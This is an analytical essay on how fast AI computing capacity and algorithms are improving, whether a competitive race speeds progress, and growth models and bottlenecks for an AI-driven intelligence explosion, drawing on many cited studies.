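The supply of computing power is still growing very fast, but more slowly than before. Bogaart and colleagues put the growth in new AI computing capacity at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling roughly every nine months, down from about sixfold in 2023. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

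Newer chips are also better at running trained models. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. For a laboratory that uses agents as researchers, the added capacity is like having more staff.

Most of the money for AI development comes from companies. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares the roughly $3.3 billion that the US government invested in non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Much of the private money went to products rather than frontier research, and both figures are now old. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

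Commitments on this scale take years to increase the supply of chips, because factories and power stations must be built first. In the meantime, some of the extra money only raises prices. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Todd found that the price of compute, which had historically fallen by about 30 per cent a year, rose by 30 per cent in four months. A company that outbids its rivals for scarce chips gets ahead of them, but the field gains little until there are more chips.

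### What money buys if algorithms matter more

Outsiders often measure the race by the size of training runs. Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. GPT-6 Astra used the most, an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 operations. The data has no figure for about half of the notable models, including many of the newest.

A disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 makes this measure look less useful. The company used fewer than 10^26 operations, and in some cases far fewer, to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, 机器之心 reports. Kaplan explained that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. If the outside estimate for Astra is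 right, companies with similar capabilities may differ nearly tenfold in the size of their training runs.

Kaplan's comparison of older OpenAI models supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. The gains came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it wants American laws to cover models trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present threshold. But companies rarely reveal that their products took less computing than people thought.

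Money still matters. Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data. Anthropic similarly argues that progress depends mostly on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly it gets results, and that few advances come from sudden insight. Money that once went into one enormous training run can pay for thousands of smaller ones.

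Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this relationship:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling only the compute makes progress about 1.37 times as fast, and doubling only the labour, whether human or AI, makes it about 1.46 times as fast. Doubling both doubles the speed. This is a higher return than the square-root rule above gives, partly because it describes a single company, which doesn't have to repeat its own secret work. The return should be lower across several competing companies.

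Money can also buy data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Developers can buy better data, by collecting and filtering text or paying experts to write it, more predictably than they can buy new ideas. But the experiments used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's threshold, and the relative gains from data and methods may be different for frontier models.

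Some algorithms help only large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A laboratory without the larger computers might test that design, see almost no benefit and drop it. Some apparent algorithmic progress therefore depends on having the money to run large experiments.

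If Kaplan is right, competitors should also find it harder to keep a lead. A rival can use a good method as soon as a departing employee explains it, whereas it would have to build its own data centre. The leader therefore has a strong reason to keep its methods secret, which again leads competitors to duplicate each other's work.

### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without a race, so any estimate of how much competition has sped it up depends on a guess about what companies would have done otherwise. The available evidence is partial and conflicting.

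Training compute was already growing fast from 2010, well before politicians and company heads talked about a race to superintelligence. That is a reason for caution about attributing too much of the growth to the present race. Researchers were already competing for better results, but the steady trend suggests that falling costs and useful products would have attracted a good deal of investment anyway.

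The 2023 surge in new capacity looks more like the effect of rivalry. It followed the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022, after which other companies rushed to buy chips. But ChatGPT also showed that millions of people wanted such a product, which gave companies a reason to buy chips even if they did not fear OpenAI. Growth in new capacity then slowed, even as people talked more about a race.

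Measures of capability also don't isolate the effect of competition. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Competition may explain why every laboratory adopted the method so quickly, but it is less clear that it explains the method's invention.

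The companies might eventually provide the data for a better comparison. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic would expect these figures to shift if laboratories coordinated their pace. If laboratories did so, comparing the figures from before and after would be the closest thing yet to an experiment.

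A rough calculation can start from Genewein and colleagues' estimates, which imply that effective compute grows 11-fold a year. That growth includes a factor of 2.5 from hardware spending and a factor of 3 from better algorithms. For a capability that is five years away at this rate, the table shows how long it would take under three invented assumptions about a world without a race.

| Without a race | Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait |
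|---|---|---|
| Spending growth is half as strong (1.58-fold) | about 7.1-fold | 6.2 years |
| Spending stays level | 4.5-fold | 8 years |
| Spending stays level and algorithmic progress falls to twofold | 3-fold | 11 years |

The first assumption seems most plausible if companies are mainly chasing customers, since they would want most of the same data centres even without a rival. In that case the race brings the capability forward by little more than a year. The last is an extreme case, but it shows how much the estimate depends on whether algorithmic progress needs ever more money for experiments.

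## Testing whether AI research can accelerate itself

Those waiting times are based on the assumption that research effort grows only when someone pays for more of it. If AI systems do the research, better software also adds researchers, and progress could speed up without extra money. But each advance makes the next one harder to find. Several recent models of an intelligence explosion use an equation from economics to compare these two effects.

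### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain how technology advances in whole economies. Applied to AI, as Ord sets it out, it reads:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- **A** is the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, the same task needs half as much compute.
- **dA/dt** is the speed at which A rises.
- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **δ** (delta) is the productivity of that labour.
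- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers work twice as fast. Below 1 they get in each other's way or repeat each other's work, so at λ = 0.6 doubling the staff makes progress only 1.52 times as fast.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

The equation is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage rate of growth:

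growth rate of A = δ · L^λ / A^β

Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same. After ten doublings, the software is 1,024 times as efficient, but A^β has risen 16-fold, so the growth rate is a sixteenth of what it was. Restoring the original growth rate would require about 100 times as many researchers, since 100^0.6 is roughly 16.

Human staff can't multiply like that for long, but AI staff might. Once AI can do all of the research, the available labour is the compute that runs the AI researchers, C, multiplied by the efficiency of their software:

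L = C · A

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large an automated research workforce could be. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. If OpenAI used all its capacity for research, it would have the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

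Putting C · A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and, after dividing by A again:

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. In the example above, software that is 1,024 times as efficient lets the same chips run 1,024 times as many AI researchers. About 100 times as many would be enough to keep up the pace, so progress accelerates. If β were 0.8, the growth rate would fall 256-fold without more researchers, and keeping up the pace would take about 10,000 times as many, so progress would slow.

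Here, r always means the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, which is 1.5 in the accelerating example and 0.75 in the slowing one. Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which would be 1.2 and 0.8 in the same examples. Both quantities pass 1 when λ = β, but they are not interchangeable in formulas.

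The model describes a growing number of AI researchers, all about equally clever. Ord therefore calls it a model of a "labour explosion" and considers it something of a lower bound, because AI could also spend its time becoming more intelligent. Chan and colleagues similarly note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

### Two worked cases

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before: 6 months, then 5.2, then 4.5. An endless series of this kind has a finite sum:

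6 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 46 months

(The 46 comes from the unrounded ratio, 0.8706.) In the model, efficiency becomes infinite at that date. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last: 6 months, then 6.9, then 7.9. Efficiency still rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

| Gain in efficiency | High returns (r = 1.5) | Steady pace (r = 1) | Low returns (r = 0.75) |
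|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| 1,024-fold (10 doublings) | 35 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 43 months | 10 years | 50 years |
| About a trillion-fold (40 doublings) | 46 months | 20 years | about 860 years |

The bottom rows are not forecasts, because Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as software runs into physical and computational limits, and nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. The top row may be more useful. A 32-fold gain takes 23 months with high returns and 40 with low ones, a large difference for a company but one that an outsider with rough data could miss. The second doubling takes 5.2 months with high returns and 6.9 with low ones, so an observer could easily mistake the start of an intelligence explosion for a year of good but ordinary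 progress.

### What a race changes

A race can increase C, because rivals buy more chips, and δ, because they may get more out of each researcher. If compute doubles in the high-return case, every stage goes 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as fast, and the 46 months fall to about 31. Raising δ by 20 per cent as well would cut them to about 25. Secrecy between rivals, however, lowers δ.

The extra compute also has to go to a single laboratory. If a race doubles the world's research compute but splits it evenly between two laboratories that share nothing, each has only as much as a single project would have had without the race and still needs 46 months.

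A race does not change the exponent, λ − β. In the low-return case, doubling the compute cuts the time for the first doubling of efficiency from six months to about four. But each doubling still takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so the fourth takes six months again and later ones take even longer. In this model, a race can make self-acceleration happen sooner but cannot create it where returns are too low.

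Continued growth in compute has a more lasting effect. In the low-return case, the growth rate holds steady when the rise in C^0.6 cancels the fall in A^(−0.2), which happens when efficiency doubles three times for every doubling of compute. If compute doubles every year, efficiency settles into doubling every four months, faster than the initial six. This lasts only as long as the spending does. Competitors who keep buying chips could therefore sustain very rapid progress without an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

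*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) relies on growth of this kind. It estimates that the compute available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the efficiency of running a model of a given ability improves about tenfold. Together, these gains would increase the AI workforce 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. However, part of the tenfold efficiency gain comes from ever larger training runs, so that gain would also shrink if companies stopped buying chips.

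The conclusion about races has an important exception, because compute can come from inside the loop. More capable AI earns money, which buys chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this financial loop. It builds on a general theory from *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026), which gives conditions for explosive growth that don't depend on r alone. In the simplified version, growth accelerates by itself if the strengths of the separate loops add up to more than 1. Neither a research loop with a strength of 0.7 nor a financial loop with a strength of 0.4 would be enough alone, but together they add up to 1.1.

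Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories get most of their budgets from investors who expect future gains, not from current revenue. If fear of a rival makes those investors pay more for each improvement in capability, a race would strengthen the financial loop and could push the total past 1, as well as saving time. This acceleration would be slower than one through software alone because it requires building chips and data centres.

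### Estimates of the returns to research

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency has grown 30 per cent a year while effort grew 20 per cent, r is 1.5. This works well when both have grown steadily for a long time, but the estimate can be very inaccurate otherwise.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers have recorded its progress in detail since 2013. They converted its playing strength into a measure of efficiency and measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew 55 per cent a year and testing 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, which is above the threshold. But when they fitted a statistical version of Jones's equation to the same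 data, allowing for random jumps such as the program's switch to neural networks in 2020, the estimate fell below the threshold, to 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

For each of four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for improvement over a long period. They counted the people who had published papers in each field, began with a very broad range of possible values for r, and used the data to narrow it.

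| Field | Central estimate of r | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logical puzzles (SAT) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for logical puzzles lies entirely above 1. The estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning, the fields closest to modern AI, are also almost the same as those from simple division. If division overstated r for computer vision as much as it did for chess, the true value would be about 0.5. Erdil and colleagues lacked the frequent measurements needed to check this.

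They also estimated r for the productivity of the whole American economy and got about 0.25. Even there, the data gave only weak evidence that the number of researchers had affected productivity at all, because the two had risen so closely together. Software does seem to offer better returns than the economy as a whole, which is a reason to think an explosion through software is at least possible.

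More recent estimates are similar. Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down.

These results share sources, so they provide few independent confirmations. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, takes its value of 1.25 for software from Erdil and colleagues. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), who built on that work in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write that both studies draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu, one of Erdil's two co-authors,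 and others. If the underlying data are misleading, much of the literature is wrong for the same reason.

Cunningham and colleagues use a different calculation and get a return of about 1, which is the threshold. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments have each tripled every year. But published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to tenfold, for the whole process of making a model. With the same growth in staff and compute, the return would be about 0.4 at the lowest estimate and about 2.1 at the highest.

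Their fuller condition also applies when AI does only part of the research, as it does now. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index made research at least 15 per cent more productive. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. That is probably an overestimate, but even a fourfold increase works out at only about 9 per cent for each point gained since February 2025. The acceleration was therefore not yet sustaining itself, though Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising.

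These estimates of r may be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues point out that compute grew quickly throughout the period these studies cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. That would make the estimates too high for a world in which compute stays fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low. They also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one.

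Even an exact value of r would not determine the timing, which also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast as today within about 17 months.

But a λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas λ usually represents duplicated work, which makes the gain less than twofold. The ratio of λ to β can be estimated from the historical data much more precisely than either value separately. If λ is 0.6 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 37 months.

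Based on these estimates, r is somewhat more likely than not to be above 1, provided that AI can do all of the research and nothing else holds it up, such as a shortage of compute for experiments. The estimates are far from ruling out a value below 1.

### Generation times and the mathematical singularity

The 46 months in the high-return case depend on the equation's implicit assumption that every small improvement contributes to research as soon as it exists. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. It may be decades for a new way of making chips, months for a better pretraining method, or seconds for a change to the software that lets a model use its tools.

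Ord's main result says when growth in such steps can produce a singularity in the mathematical sense. There are two conditions, and both must hold:

1. The generation times, added together for ever, come to a finite total.
2. The improvements, added together for ever, have no upper limit.

If the generation times have no finite total, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite on that date. If the times have a finite total, infinitely many generations happen within that time, and capability passes every finite level if the improvements add up without limit. If the improvements add up to a finite total, capability stays limited, however fast the generations go by.

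In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an example in which AI researchers double computer speed in 2 years, then 1, then ½, and so on. The times add up to four years while speed doubles without limit, so both conditions hold. Yudkowsky's later illustration uses the same series.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later found that the speed need not double each time for a singularity to occur. If the *n*th generation works *n*² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2, ½, 2/9 years and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If it works only *n* times as fast, they take 2, 1, ⅔, ½ years and so on, and the total grows without limit. The singularity then never comes, although the process would still complete 82 generations in the first ten years and more than 12,000 in the first twenty.

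If every generation of AI takes the same time to develop, larger improvements per generation cannot make capability infinite by a finite date. Suppose a new system arrives every six months and its capability score is the square of the previous one. Starting from 2, the score is 4 after six months, 16 after a year, 65,536 after two years and more than 4 billion after two and a half. The doubling time shrinks towards zero and the score eventually outgrows any exponential, but it is still finite on every date. Ord therefore warns against confusing doubling time with generation time, since a single generation can contain many doublings.

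Faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity is rare in the smooth version of the model. It happens, for example, if the number of AI researchers grows and each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of that number. When growth comes in steps, Ord expects this outcome by default, because it requires only that improvements get larger fast enough, not that generation times approach zero.

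Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each generation takes could approach zero. If no generation in Solomonoff's example can take less than an eighth of a year (about six and a half weeks), the times in years become 2, 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, ⅛ and so on. After four years, when speed would become infinite in the original example, it has doubled six times and is 64 times its starting value. From then on it doubles eight times a year, a 256-fold annual increase.

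Ord finds a similar course plausible for an actual intelligence explosion. Progress would begin at the exponential rate set by human researchers. As AI took over more of the work, generation times would fall and the growth rate would climb. Once generation times could fall no further, progress would continue at a much faster exponential rate, then level off as the systems approached some ceiling.

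A race affects generation times much as it affects compute. Rivals have a reason to train and test each system more quickly. If every generation took half as long, Solomonoff's four years would become two, but the series 2 + 1 + ⅔ + ½ + … would still grow without limit even with every term halved. Competition would shorten the generations, but a singularity would still depend on whether they could keep shrinking quickly enough.

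It would be hard to tell from the early figures which kind of growth was under way. If capability rose 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would never reach a singularity, though the early figures might resemble the approach to one. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can identify the kind of growth without strong assumptions about what happens later.

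The distinction matters less for safety than for mathematics. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

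## Looking for bottlenecks that would slow or stop a take-off

The estimates of r assume that AI can do every part of AI research and that nothing else runs short. A laboratory with a million AI researchers would still have a limited number of chips for experiments and have to wait for training runs to finish. It might also need human judgment or real-world results to determine whether a new model was any good.

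### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up 90 days of the work but not the other ten. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, a 5.3-fold gain. At a hundred times as fast, it takes 10.9 days, a 9.2-fold gain. Even if AI's part took no time at all, the other ten days would remain, so the project could go at most ten times as fast. In general:

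maximum speed-up = 1 / (share of the work that AI cannot speed up)

Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, an argument he credits to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. For the same reason, heavy use of AI can have a small effect at first. Chan and colleagues report that between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent. If AI did that 26 per cent instantly but gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

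The share of research tasks that only humans can do can shrink, however. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a combination of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, and lets the human-only share fall as the technology improves. If that share starts at a tenth and falls by a fifth (an invented figure) each time AI software doubles in efficiency, then after ten doublings it is about 1 per cent, and the maximum speed-up has risen from tenfold to about 93-fold. Chan and colleagues think that fast enough automation could overcome such bottlenecks, but they know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

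A race gives laboratories a reason to remove slow human steps, including safety checks, and that reason grows stronger as AI speeds up the rest of the work. In the example, suppose that five of the ten days AI cannot shorten are human checks on the new model. While the project takes 100 days, skipping the checks saves 5 per cent of the time. Once AI has cut the other work to almost nothing, skipping them saves about half.

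### Compute for experiments

The most disputed bottleneck is compute. Researchers have to test new methods in experiments, so beyond some point extra researchers would only be waiting for chips. And because ideas get harder to find, a laboratory would need more and more experiments to keep progressing at the same rate.

How much scarce compute would slow a take-off depends on how well extra thinking can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 2, a 1 per cent fall in the price of compute relative to wages leads a laboratory to use 2 per cent more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, compute and thinking are substitutes, and more thinking can keep raising the pace of research even if compute stays fixed. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute limits how fast research can go.

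Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates these ceilings with a standard formula that weights thinking and compute equally. The middle column shows the result of the same formula for a thousandfold increase in thinking.

| σ | Pace with 1,000 times as much thinking | Ceiling with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 2 times today's |
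| 0.67 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | none |

One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing puts σ at 0.7. If that value applied to AI research, the research could speed up to only about six times its present pace. Forethought doubts that such figures carry over. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. AI researchers can also test ideas on small models and stop hopeless experiments early, which factories have no equivalent way of doing. Forethought's best guess for AI research is a σ between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute would restrict the later stages of an intelligence explosion much more than the early ones. Forethought puts the chance of a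 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent. These estimates are judgements informed by conversations with AI researchers.

### Why the same data gave opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ inside AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they compared each company's research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. Compute had become far cheaper, and the companies had bought far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes.

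They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, no amount of thinking could make up for a lack of experiments.

An invented example shows how the same purchases can give two values of σ. Wages stay level, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a company buys 100 times as much research compute per employee. Compute use has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold fall in price, so σ is 2. But if the largest models have meanwhile grown 1,000-fold, an experiment at that size now costs 100 times as much as before, and the company can run only a tenth as many per employee. Measured in these experiments, use has fallen tenfold in response to a 100-fold rise in price,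 so σ is 0.5.

The choice matters because σ determines what an explosion through software alone requires. If σ is above 1, r only has to be above 1. If σ is below 1, ideas have to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

Their data cannot settle which version is right. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, and fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They call the results of their checks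 qualitatively similar, but this one is below the threshold of 1 rather than above it, though it is too imprecise to rule out a value of 1.

### Do experiments have to be large?

The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Forethought argues that they can. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. More efficient software also reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, so a laboratory can run more of them on the same chips.

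Some methods may show their value only at large scale. Davidson gives the example of a design that looks almost useless in a small run. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but they consider the question open.

Compute could prevent an explosion even without a hard ceiling. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending at a frontier laboratory goes on compute. If σ is exactly 1 and only the amount of thinking grows, r must be multiplied by the remaining third. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then become about 0.4 to 0.6, all below the threshold. With the formula Tadepalli used for Anthropic, which gives labour a weight of 0.55, they become about 0.7 to 1.05. Forethought, by contrast, thinks returns are comfortably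 high enough for an explosion when σ is 1. The two positions are much closer if better software multiplies experiments as well as researchers, which again depends on whether small experiments are good enough.

There is now some direct evidence that better thinking can save compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models and 24 human experts on eight research problems, with at least two experts on each. The participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code on a single chip for up to 40 hours. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). For the leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

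That is a rapid improvement, and it favours Forethought's view. But the problems were small and quick to score, so we cannot tell from them whether good judgement also saves compute when an idea needs a test on thousands of chips. The effect of thinking for longer was less certain. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, but the uncertainty interval included no gain.

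A race eases the compute bottleneck if it adds chips, but bidding wars and duplicated experiments make it worse. If compute is a hard bottleneck, the side with more chips for experiments can progress almost proportionally faster, and export controls would matter even more than they do now. The secrecy of a race also cuts laboratories off from outside ideas. Ho and Whitfill point out that OpenAI often draws on academic research, and that a component of today's language models was heavily inspired by work on computer vision.

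### Waiting for training runs

A frontier training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every generation of AI needs a new run of that length, a laboratory can produce at most four generations a year, however good its researchers are.

Developers can repeatedly improve an existing model after pretraining, which takes less time than pretraining a new one. They can also use better algorithms to shorten the pretraining run. A tenfold gain in training efficiency could cut a 90-day run to nine days, but the new model would be no more capable than the old one. The laboratory would have to train for 90 days again to get the full benefit in capability. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far these workarounds can go.

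Splitting a run across more chips can shorten it, up to a point. Extra chips help less when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one. Jaffe and Sherburn observe that a larger cluster allows more experiments in each round, while more time allows more rounds of learning. A race can add chips but not time. Ho and Whitfill warn that Jones's equation could greatly exaggerate the effect of suddenly adding millions of AI researchers, because it doesn't limit how much parallel work can help.

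### Success that is hard to measure

AI learns fastest when a computer can check its answers. A faster program is easy to recognise, but a promising research direction or a trustworthy model is not. Researchers may have to invent their own measures of success for these.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scoring method on four of their problems. Opus 5.0's compute advantage over the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, which took it from slightly better than the experts to clearly worse. The much weaker Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the experts had seen the scoring method. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble the likely hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the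 final score poorly. Vague goals therefore seem to slow AI models doing research without stopping them, and newer models may handle such goals better.

Rivalry could make this problem worse if companies compete on published test scores, since a model that does well on the tests may be no better at research.

### Reed's argument about feedback from the world

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that superintelligence in every field would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Rendall and colleagues describe this essay and Thorstad's paper as perhaps the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. Reed's reasoning runs as follows:

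1. AI cannot get good at most tasks without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. Learning more from each example would not help, because for most tasks the relevant data do not exist.
4. Simulations cannot supply the data either.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

As evidence that AI needs practice, Reed points to its uneven abilities. Models that beat law graduates on the bar exam could not do a lawyer's work. One reply is that training in one field might improve performance in others, as it did when developers trained early language models on more text. Reed sees little evidence that today's training on specific tasks generalises in this way, and says an engineer may spend a week building exercises to fix one weakness.

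The claim about missing data is strongest for work that leaves few written traces. The internet holds a great deal of advice on running a company or negotiating, but few complete records of anyone doing either. Code is an exception because the text is the work. Chan and colleagues agree that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain the current rate of progress after 2028. They add that models can generate their own practice in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the results, but may need slower and more expensive feedback from the real world in fields such as biology.

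Reed rejects simulation partly because an AI system could not judge success at a task it did not yet understand. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known programming test. Reed also argues, more speculatively, that markets reveal preferences that do not exist as data until people act on them. This argument is persuasive for business and politics but weaker for engineering and other fields where the laws of physics determine what works, although a simulation may leave out something important there too.

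The most serious objection is that AI might learn on the job, as people do. A system that could learn a new trade in a few days would not need the data in advance. Reed answers that researchers could not develop such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But laboratories already have problems from programming, science, games and their customers' work, and nobody knows how much variety the method would need.

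Reed's argument also leaves the central feedback loop largely intact. Reed concedes in a footnote that coding is a clear exception, because an AI company can use its own products and learn from the results. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish between narrow abilities, which might be enough to speed up AI research, and the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. If Reed is right, AI could become extremely good at designing AI while remaining mediocre at much else.

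Commercial competition eases this bottleneck because companies race to deploy their models in as many industries as possible. A secret government project would worsen it by cutting the AI off from customers. China's emphasis on industrial AI would become an advantage, because its factories would supply the feedback that American laboratories lacked.

### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad argues against the strong claim that AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Chalmers had cited Alan Turing, who was somewhat more able than the average person and whose extra ability led to the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of a field, when the easy ideas were still available, cannot show that returns will stay high.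 This criticism is fair, but much weaker claims, such as a few years of progress at ten times the present rate, would still matter for a race and need less evidence.

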